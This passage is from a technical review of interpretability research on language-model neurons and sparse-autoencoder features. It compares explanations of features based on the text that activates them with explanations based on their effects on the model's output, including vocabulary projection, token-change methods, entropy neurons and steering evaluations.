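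"Makes 'an' more likely" is a short and fairly complete description of the neuron's effect. It is harder to describe when the neuron is active. The last token is "picked" in both prompts, so the difference comes from a fruit named three words earlier, and in other sentences it would come from something else. A full description would have to cover every place where the model is about to output a singular noun that begins with a vowel sound.

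The patching result comes from one pair of prompts and leaves half of the gap unexplained. But the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The word occurred about 12,000 times in this text, but the model made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. If the neuron follows the model's predictions, as these results suggest, then "active before 'an'" would be a poor explanation even of its activations, because it would cover thousands of places where the model was predicting something else.

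Other neurons are harder to link to a single word. One in layer 28 of the same model appears to make both "though" and "however" more likely, so its link to either word looks noisy when researchers study that word alone.

### One word, several contexts

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call neurons of this kind next-token neurons and investigate what activates them. They score each neuron by how well its output weights match its best-matching token:

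$$s_i = \max_{t \in V}\ \langle w^{\,i}_{\text{out}},\, e^t \rangle$$

where $w^{\,i}_{\text{out}}$ is the vector of neuron $i$'s output weights, $e^t$ is the model's vector for token $t$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large, the best-matching neuron for a token is usually in one of the later layers. Neo and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers and found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated each neuron most strongly.

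They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head helps to activate a neuron when the vector it adds points in the same direction as the neuron's input weights. Neo and colleagues counted a head as active on a prompt when this match was more than two standard deviations above the average across heads.

Different attention heads can activate the same neuron in different phrases. One head contributes to the neuron for "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". One head activates the neuron for "number" in rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and another activates it in identification, as in "passport number". These contexts mainly share the word that comes next, so an explanation based only on the earlier text needs a separate clause for each phrase.

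GPT-4 had difficulty describing the contexts. Neo and colleagues had it explain when each head was active, then classify new prompts using only that explanation. The explanations for GPT-2 Large scored 0.575 on average, where guessing gives about 0.5, compared with 0.558 for heads paired with randomly chosen late-layer neurons. Scores were higher for smaller models, reaching 0.650 in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 consistently failed to identify heads that are active when the prompt repeats an earlier phrase. For one of them it proposed "a more complex context", probably because the repeated phrases had nothing in common.

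Removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that other heads take over when one is removed.

### Why the effect can stay simple when the input does not

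Paulo and colleagues argue that explaining a feature by its inputs gets harder as the subject model gets better at difficult tasks, because the explainer has to find a description that approximates everything the model has computed up to that layer. To explain the same feature by its effect, the explainer only needs to find a simple pattern in the model's output, and for some features that pattern could remain simple however capable the model is.

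As an invented example, suppose a model is given the moves of a chess game, and a late feature raises the logit of "resigns" whenever one side's position is hopeless. To predict where the feature is active, a scorer would need to follow the game and judge the position about as well as the subject model does. But it would need no chess skill to understand the description "makes the model write that a player resigns".

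Paulo and colleagues give the example of feature 157 in an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 32 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. When the feature is active, the model is more likely to write words associated with reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. It activates where words about reputation are likely to come next, and recognising those contexts requires predicting the next word. The explanation written from excerpts that activate the feature had a detection score of 0.6, below the SAE's median of 0.74.

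A score of 0.6 is weak evidence on its own. About a quarter of the features in those experiments scored below 0.63, and a feature can score low because its explanation is bad or because it has no simple description of any kind. Paulo and colleagues therefore checked whether low-scoring features tend to have effects that are easier to explain. In layer 32, they found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing scores of ordinary explanations and the scores of effect-based explanations, which is consistent with their hypothesis. The correlation was weaker still in early layers and in layer 41, close to the output.

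Someone who wants to steer a model by forcing a feature to a high value while the model generates text needs to know how the feature affects the output, and a correlation with the input doesn't establish that. Paulo and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that causal relationships hold up better than correlations when the kind of text changes.

Despite these two advantages, an output description is incomplete. We can't tell from "raises words about reputation" when the feature will be active, which we would need to know to use it as a warning sign, for example. The argument for output descriptions also depends on the effect being simple. This is least likely in early and middle layers, because many later layers process what the feature adds. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, effects were easier to explain in later layers.

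### Neurons that make the likely word less likely

Some neurons are most active when the model is confident about the next token, and they reduce that confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), studied entropy neurons, which have large output weights but barely change any token's logit directly. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

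Entropy neurons act through the final normalization. GPT-2 Small's internal vectors have 768 dimensions, but its output matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the vector larger without favouring any token. Normalization then scales the whole vector down, including the part that determines the logits, so all the logits shrink together.

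Suppose that three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and that an entropy neuron halves them:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less sure of its first choice. To test whether these neurons act through the normalization scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons with their averages, once in the ordinary way and once with the scale held fixed. With the scale fixed, the effect on the model's prediction error was much smaller. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale fixed made no significant difference. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models.

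The text on which a neuron is active can be misleading about what the neuron does. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is especially active when a passage repeats, because the model can then copy the earlier text with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. In an ordinary web text, the neuron was active on "Mes" in a misspelling of "mesotherapy". The model confidently predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the penalty for the wrong prediction. An explainer that studied the excerpts could easily decide that the neuron helps to complete repeated phrases and long words, when it makes those completions less likely.

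Another neuron, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. Stolfo and colleagues call it a token frequency neuron. It makes the model less confident, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

Both kinds of neuron fit Paulo and colleagues' definition, since "makes the model less sure" is easy to explain in natural language. But that description mentions no token or topic, so an explanation written from the tokens a feature makes more likely would miss this effect. Stolfo and colleagues studied single neurons in the final layer, and we can't infer from their results how many SAE features work the same way.

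### How common are they, and in which layers?

The best estimates come from Liu and Deng, who classify SAE features from weights alone, without running any text through the model. They calculate two lists of scores for each feature $i$, with one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_E^{\,i} = W_{\text{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U^{\,i} = \mathrm{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\,W_U$$

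The input projection, $\ell_E^{\,i}$, compares the weights that the SAE uses to compute the feature's activation with the model's input token embeddings ($W_E$). A token with a high score tends to activate the feature. The output projection, $\ell_U^{\,i}$, is the vocabulary projection, which multiplies the feature's direction by the output matrix ($W_U$) to estimate which tokens' logits the feature raises.

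Liu and Deng treat a projection as meaningful if its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike, the model represents those tokens by similar vectors, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that meets these criteria has "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. A language model that saw only the top five tokens judged whether they shared one meaning. Its judgements agreed closely with Liu and Deng's classification, with an average kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

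These are the average pass rates over all layers:

| Subject model | Input projection | Output projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 20.8% |

We can't read these percentages as the true shares of input and output features, because they depend heavily on the cutoffs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. For the output projection of Gemma 2 9B, looser cutoffs gave 50.5% and stricter ones 10.0%. The changes from layer to layer are more reliable, especially for the output projection, whose pattern stayed nearly the same under all the cutoffs they tried. The input projection's pattern held up fairly well under cutoffs close to the chosen ones, but over the full range its rank correlation with the original pattern fell as low as 0.72 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.785 in Llama.

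In Llama, the input projection passes very often in the first layers and hardly ever after the first third of the model. The output projection's pass rate rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half of the features in the last layer. In Gemma, both projections pass often in the first and last layers and rarely in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, whereas Llama uses two separate matrices. An early Gemma feature that recognises a word can therefore look as if it promotes that word, which makes the vocabulary projection harder to interpret.

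Liu and Deng also tested whether the output projection predicts a real effect. For each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama, they drew 100 features that had passed. They took the text on which each feature was most active, cut it off at the token where the activation peaked, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. For comparison, they zeroed a feature from the same layer that had failed all three tests, had a direction of nearly the same length, and was active at the same token. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with about 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison feature.

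The result supports the projection, but the comparison is biased in its favour in two ways. The logit measured is that of the passing feature's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect. The features are also matched by the length of their directions but not necessarily by activation. The passing feature was at its peak, while the other just happened to be active there, so removing the other one probably removed less. The change in the model's whole set of predictions, which doesn't depend on the choice of token, was also much larger for the passing features. But the test records only the size of the change in the logit, not its direction, so it doesn't establish that the feature raises its top token. The three tests also look only at the tokens with the highest scores, so a feature with a clear lowering effect could fail them.

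### Can one feature be both?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give every feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that rank highest in its vocabulary projection. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences and find the token in each on which the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20 top-ranked ones.

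For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the strongest activation in the prompt to the feature. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest:

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ its probability, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For any highly ranked token the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the amplified feature gives to one of its own tokens.

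Two features of Gemma 2 2B have opposite patterns of input and output scores. One, in layer 8, has "PRIMARY", "Primary" and similar spellings as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

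Across 100 random features per layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high and output scores near zero in the first half of each model, while the last third showed the reverse. The low early output scores are compatible with Liu and Deng's finding that removing a feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B typically changed the logit of its top token by about 1.4. A change of that size alters a token's odds by a factor of about four, which still leaves a very unlikely token very unlikely.

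Few features had high input and output scores, and for most of those that did, the scores were misleading. One feature in layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is also in the feature's list of 20 tokens, much lower down, and this is enough to raise the output score. Similarly, amplifying a feature for "mission" led to "statement". These features recognise a word, and amplifying them makes the model write what usually follows it.

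Few features score highly on both measures, partly because of how the scores are defined. Both use the same 20 tokens, so a feature can score highly on both only if it is active on a word and also promotes that word or a closely related one. This condition is hard to meet because words seldom follow themselves. A hypothetical feature that is active on "San" and promotes "Francisco" would be easy to describe by either its input or its output, yet its input score would be 0 unless "San" was among its 20 tokens. The results of Arad and colleagues are good evidence that recognising a word and promoting that same word are separate functions, but they don't show that few features have simple descriptions of both their input and their output.

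The output score is also useful for choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores improved results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, two- to threefold over the figures the benchmark had published for SAEs. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, the average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2 times). Ranking features by statistical importance is less dependable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, with several such rankings, steering did not consistently improve as more of the top-ranked features were added.

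### Features that direct attention

Arad and colleagues found low values of both scores in the middle layers, and Liu and Deng found the lowest pass rates there in Gemma. A feature in these layers may have a role that no list of tokens can describe. Liu and Deng looked for one such role, in which the feature changes where the next layer's attention heads copy information from.

At each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that token and the more information it copies from it. When a feature is active, its direction is part of the input from which the next layer computes both vectors. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly one feature, as part of a query, matches another, as part of a key. They multiplied the first feature's direction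 by the head's query weights and the second's by its key weights, took the dot product of the results, and divided it by the square root of the number of entries in each. They then converted these scores into shares of attention. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

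| Subject model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages also depend on the cutoffs and on a simulation in which every feature in the SAE competes for attention, whereas only a small fraction are active in a real text. Llama's SAE has twice as many features as Gemma's, so its features face more competition, which may explain part of Llama's lower rates.

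Ablation gives more direct evidence. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the next layer's attention at that token more than removing a comparison feature did, and the typical ratio was at least 43 to 1 in every layer tested. For key hubs, the share was 88–98% and the ratio was between 9 and 37. The changes for key hubs were small in absolute terms, at most about 0.003 in the average attention from later tokens. As in the logit test, the comparison features were matched on direction length but not on activation.

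These matches are strongest overall in the middle layers of all three models. In Gemma, most of the features with the strongest matches fail the vocabulary tests. In early Llama layers, by contrast, features that recognise particular tokens can have stronger matches than the rest, perhaps because later tokens need to attend to those tokens. To describe a feature that directs attention, an explainer would need data on which tokens the next layer reads from when the feature is active, and the standard prompts don't include it.

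## How can a feature's effect on the output be turned into an explanation?

To describe a feature's effect, an explainer needs evidence of that effect in its prompt. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to supply it. Both produce a list of tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, which the explainer then sums up in a sentence. Vocabulary projection computes the list from the model's weights. Token change forces the feature to a high value and records how the logits change. The study tested both methods on about 12,000 features of four models and compared them with ordinary explanations, which are based on text that activates the feature.

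### Computing the list from the weights

For a feature with direction $d_i$, vocabulary projection calculates

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the model's final normalization. This is the same calculation as the output projection of Liu and Deng, with one score in $\mathbf{w}$ for every token.

Take an invented model whose internal vectors have only two entries, and a feature with the direction (1, −1). Leaving out the normalization, the score of each token is the product of the first entries plus the product of the second entries:

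| Token | Row of the output matrix | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | (0.9, −0.8) | 0.9 + 0.8 | 1.7 |
| the | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 − 0.2 | −0.1 |
| he | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.5 − 0.6 | −1.1 |

The feature raises "her", lowers "he" and leaves "the" almost unchanged. Each unit of activation widens the gap between "her" and "he" by 2.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of "her" against "he" by about 16. In a real model, the final normalization acts on the feature's direction together with everything else the layers have added, so the scores are better for ranking tokens than for measuring the size of a change.

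Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They warned it that the list might include noise, such as unrelated terms or programming jargon, and asked for one specific sentence about the theme shared by the most relevant tokens. For the toy feature, a good answer would be "female pronouns". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the results of all their output-based methods are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, although no alternative they tried for this prompt was significantly better.

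The calculation could use the SAE's input weights instead of the feature's direction, or the input embeddings instead of the output matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations on small samples and chose the feature's direction with the output matrix. They based the choice on how well the explanations predict activations, which is an odd test for a method meant to describe effects, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The better reason for the choice is that this combination corresponds to what the feature adds to the logits.

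The calculation leaves out everything that happens between the feature's layer and the output. Suppose a later neuron in the toy model also has input weights of (1, −1). When the feature adds (1, −1) to the internal vector, the neuron's activation rises by 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. If the neuron writes (−0.5, 0.5) for each unit of activation, it adds (−1, 1), which cancels the feature's contribution. No logit changes, but the projection still gives 1.7 for "her". Features in early layers have the most layers after them, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that explanations from projection described the output worse in early layers and gradually improved with depth. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that such explanations are correlational, not causal.

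The explainer can also describe only what a list of tokens can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the method may struggle with features that track a token's position in the text. The entropy neurons of Stolfo and colleagues are another case where it may struggle.

### Measuring the effect by running the model

Token change includes the later layers, because it runs the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the logits at every position. They then ran the same prompts with the feature clamped, meaning fixed, at a high value $m$. The score of a token $v$ is its average change in logit:

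$$\Delta(v)=\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[z_{p,t}(v \mid a_i=m)-z_{p,t}(v)\Big]$$

Here $z_{p,t}(v)$ is the logit of $v$ at position $t$ of prompt $p$, $a_i$ is the feature's activation, and $k$ and $n$ are both 32, so each score averages over 1,024 positions. GPT-4o mini then received the 20 tokens at each end of the list. In the toy model with the cancelling neuron, every $\Delta(v)$ would correctly be zero.

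Token change measures a real effect, but under unusual conditions, because an SAE feature would normally be off at most of the 1,024 positions. The average shows what the feature promotes in text in general, and may miss an effect that depends on the kind of text where the feature is normally active.

Projection and token change both take little computation for a handful of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that explaining every neuron of Gemma 2 2B with either method takes two to three orders of magnitude less computation than with activating examples, even if the examples come from a sample of only 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The estimate makes sense for projection, which needs one matrix multiplication per feature, but it is hard to reconcile with the procedure for token change. A single pass over the 25,000 sequences (3.2 million tokens) records the activations of every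 feature, whereas token change needs a separate clamped run of 1,024 tokens for each feature. By that count, token change processes more text than the sample contains once there are more than about 3,100 features, and a single SAE usually has at least 16,000.

### One test for each side

The study covered 4,160 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 of Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 of GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions. Some of the SAEs work on the residual stream, the model's running internal vector, and others on the output of a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that contains the neurons.

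Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly used activating-example explanations that were already on Neuronpedia, which GPT-4o mini had written from the five sentences that activated each feature most strongly. For the Llama neurons they also had explanations from Transluce, a research lab that generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. They combined the methods in three ways. The raw combination gave the explainer all the evidence in a single prompt, and the joined combination listed the separate explanations one after another. The third, in which a language model summarised the separate explanations, did worse in every comparison.

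In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, read an explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers ran all ten through the subject model and took the highest activation in each. With $\bar m$ for the average over five sentences, the explanation passes if

$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}}$$

This criterion is lenient. If the feature stays at zero on the unrelated sentences, it only has to activate on one of the other five for the explanation to pass, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" could pass even if the feature needs "don't" before "stop". For an SAE feature, though, a useless explanation usually fails, because both averages are zero and a tie doesn't count. For a neuron, whose activation is seldom exactly zero, a useless explanation passes about half the time, so pass rates for neurons and SAE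 features are not comparable.

In the output test, the subject model continued three neutral openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens while the researchers clamped the feature at four strengths, two positive and two negative. This gave 12 short texts. They made two more sets in the same way from two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then received the explanation and the three sets, and had to decide which set came from the explained feature, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

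To make the three sets comparable, the researchers chose each clamping value so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, an idea they took from the intervention scoring of Paulo and colleagues. They used KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Higher values gave similar pass rates on 800 features but worse text. For a feature about buying things, for example, the model wrote little except "purchase".

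Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is noisy, and some of the noise comes from the texts it reads. In the one complete set they publish, for a feature about epidemics and invasions, the six texts from positive values all mention a crisis or pest, while the six from negative values are unrelated. At least for that feature, half of what the judge read was no help. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features to check whether the judge could stand in for people. The judge passed a statistical test for replacing all three, with an allowance of 0.15 in its favour. This supports the average scores, but a third of entirely wrong explanations would still pass the judge's task by luck, so a pass for one feature is weak evidence.

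Even a pass that isn't due to luck shows only that the explanation fits the feature's texts better than it fits the texts of two random features. Suppose a feature promotes the names of rivers. The explanations "rivers", "water" and "geography" would probably all pass if the two random features were for legal terms and programming code, so passing doesn't show which of the three is right. Fuzzing and detection have the same weakness when the false cases are random excerpts.

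### What the comparison found

These pass rates are percentages averaged over layers, with the input test first and the output test second. The 95% margins are one to three points.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on internal vector | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on MLP output | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on internal vector | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
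| Activating examples, best of several | | | | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Projection and token change, raw | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

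Activating examples beat both output methods on the input test for every kind of feature. An explainer shown text on which the feature is active can name the words a sentence needs to activate it, whereas one shown only promoted tokens must assume that the feature also responds to the words it promotes. That assumption is often right for the internal vector of Gemma 2 2B, where projection is only 6.5 points behind, but usually wrong for the MLP output, where projection is almost 30 points behind.

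The two output methods have an advantage on the output test because steering a feature makes its promoted tokens appear in the text. The judge is instructed to look for the explanation's literal words as well as its themes, so an explanation made up of promoted words is easy to match. The output test is therefore close to the evidence the output methods start from, just as the input test is close to activating examples.

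The output methods clearly beat activating examples on the output test for Gemma 2 2B and for the Llama neurons. Their advantage is weak or absent elsewhere, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the pattern as holding across all models and feature types. For the internal vector of Llama 3.1 8B, projection is 7.6 points behind activating examples on the output test, and token change is level with them. For GPT-2 small, with SAEs on the internal vector, all three methods score between 42.8 and 44.1 in the appendix results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute some of the noise in GPT-2 to the model's small size.

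The output scores look less impressive once we allow for guessing. If the judge recognises the right set in a share $q$ of cases and guesses in the rest, the pass rate is $q + (1-q)/3$. The best score for Gemma's internal vector, 66.9%, then corresponds to $q \approx 0.50$, and the 49.2% for activating examples to $q \approx 0.24$. For Gemma's MLP output, activating examples score 35.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance, so explanations based on them gave the judge essentially no information about what those features do when steered. Even the best combination reaches only $q \approx 0.25$ for the MLP output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the internal vector only gradually, which may make its features harder to steer. The steered texts would then be hard to tell apart, whatever the explanation.

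Combining the evidence helps because a single explanation can then cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and each test measures one of these. For Gemma's internal vector, the raw combination of all three methods beats each separate method by at least eight points on both tests. However, raw combinations do better on the input test and joined explanations on the output test, and the difference can be large. For Gemma's MLP output, the joined explanations score 31.6% on the input test, far below the 50.4% for activating examples alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the length and format of the explanation are responsible, but they did not test this. Combining is not the best approach for the Llama neurons, where projection alone scores highest on the output test and Transluce's explanations score highest on the input test.

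Human ratings gave similar results. Six graduate students rated three kinds of explanation for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. Activating examples scored higher than projection on the input side, projection scored higher on the output side, and the raw combination scored highest on both. Projection's lead on the output side was smaller than expected from the judge's scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to detect slight changes across many texts. That is plausible, since the judge also did better than the students at choosing the right set.

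### Features with two different descriptions

One feature in the study activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and steering it makes the model write about war. Describing it only as "business competition" would leave out this effect, and describing it only as "war" would suggest that it activates on text about battles. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

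Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared explanations from activating examples with explanations from projection by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, half from the internal vector and half from MLP outputs. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example, explained from activating text | The same feature, explained by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror, drama and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as drama, horror and suspense |
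| Composition (two aspects that complete each other) | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction (projection gives a broader concept) | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different (no clear relation) | 13% | Notable places, organizations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists the tokens behind the second example. The feature is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "weekend", "day" and "year". It probably helps the model write phrases like "election year".

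For the feature in the "different" group, the explanation from token change mentions the word "general" itself, while the one from projection is about self-reflection and generalization. The explainer may have built a theme from one promoted word. If so, at least some of the 13% reflect poor explanations rather than unrelated sides.

These shares don't estimate how often the two sides differ across all features. The sample is small, and the comparison includes only explanations that passed both tests, which probably leaves out features with no simple description on one side. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported results less favourable to explanations that cover only one side. It examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B whose explanations of both sides had passed its own tests. The two sides had the same meaning for 29.3% of the features and different but related meanings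 for 63.7%, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations like Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no established connection, including a first-layer feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a language model helped classify the pairs and the second sample covered only the internal vector. In both, however, most features needed more than one description.

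Liu and colleagues also tested token change with a stricter grade than the three-way choice. It measures the share of the total rise in logits that falls on tokens the explanation covers, minus a penalty for tokens it wrongly includes. On 100 features, explanations from token change scored 27.8%, against 66.7% for a system that revises its explanations for up to ten rounds. That system used the same score to guide its revisions, so some of the gap was inevitable. Still, 27.8% is low for a method that starts from the promoted tokens. An explanation can be good enough to pick out the right set from three and still leave out most of the effect.

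### Waking dead features

Activating examples can't explain a feature that never activates in the text sample. Researchers call such features dead, and they make up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs. Some probably do activate, but rarely. When Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

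Projection and token change still work on a dead feature, because neither needs activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia and tried to activate each one with about 1,600 prompts. Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the explanations, and the remaining prompts were random combinations of tokens from the two lists. At least one prompt succeeded for 62% of the features on the internal vector (491 features) and 9.1% of those on MLP outputs (85).

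One feature in layer 23 promoted tokens about games and players, and it activated on a line about player choices and branching stories. When the researchers amplified it, the model continued neutral openings with remarks about game balance and searches for team-mates.

Most of the successes came from less natural prompts. In 73% of them, the prompt that worked was a single token from the lists, placed after the marker that opens every text, and only 12% came from the sentences that Gemini wrote. Since Gemma's input and output matrices are the same, a direction that promotes "player" is similar to the vector that the model starts from when it reads "player". An SAE on the internal vector receives that starting vector almost directly when the prompt is one word. An SAE on an MLP's output doesn't, which may be why so few of its features activated. It is also unclear how many features would have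 activated on any 1,600 short prompts. Running the same number of prompts built from random vocabulary would settle that. The result shows that many features labelled dead can activate, but one-word prompts give little evidence of when they would do so in ordinary text.

### When more evidence did not help

EleutherAI had tried something similar in 2024, with a different result. It used Llama 3 70B to explain SAE features of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, and also gave it the strength of each activation, the tokens that the feature promotes according to vocabulary projection, and instructions to reason step by step. None of these additions significantly raised the detection and fuzzing scores. EleutherAI found that the explainer tended to overthink and focus on irrelevant details, which made its explanations vaguer, and suggested that the explainer's size and the compression used to run it might be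 the cause.

The difference in grading can be only part of the explanation. Detection and fuzzing check only whether an explanation predicts activations, and a correct statement about promoted tokens may not help with that. But in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, promoted tokens also improved results on the input test. Adding projection to activating examples raised the pass rate from 56.6% to 66.9% for Gemma's internal vector and from 44.4% to 59.6% for GPT-2's.

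Extra words in an explanation can help on one input test and hurt on the other. In the later study, a model writes five sentences from the explanation, and one hit can be enough, so mentioning more words gives the model more chances even if some of the words are wrong. In detection and fuzzing, the scorer judges existing excerpts, and extra themes in the explanation can lead it to accept excerpts on which the feature is off. The starting points may also matter, since five top sentences leave a lot of room for improvement and EleutherAI's own comparisons used between ten and forty excerpts. The explainers also differed, with GPT-4o mini in one case and a compressed Llama in the other. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

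Explainer models are increasingly shown the tokens a feature promotes. In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed its version of OpenAI's original prompt to include the tokens with the highest projected logits. Among twenty recent explanations from this prompt, all by Gemini 2.0 Flash for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, none describes what the feature makes the model write. Most describe the input text, as in "Legal citations" or "dates and numerical ranges", and several are uninformative, as in "unclear" or "gibberish/randomness". One feature is labelled "network", although the displayed text is part of the name of a court case. The word may have come from the list of promoted tokens, but a reader cannot tell whether it describes the feature's input or its effect on the output.

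The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, varies its guidance by layer. It instructs the explainer to expect surface features in shallow layers and output-oriented ones in deep layers, and to rely more on the activating text in earlier layers when that evidence is clearer. The explainer may override this guidance if the evidence contradicts it. The guidance makes sense given that projection is weak in early layers, but it also sets the explainer's expectations before it has seen any evidence about the feature.

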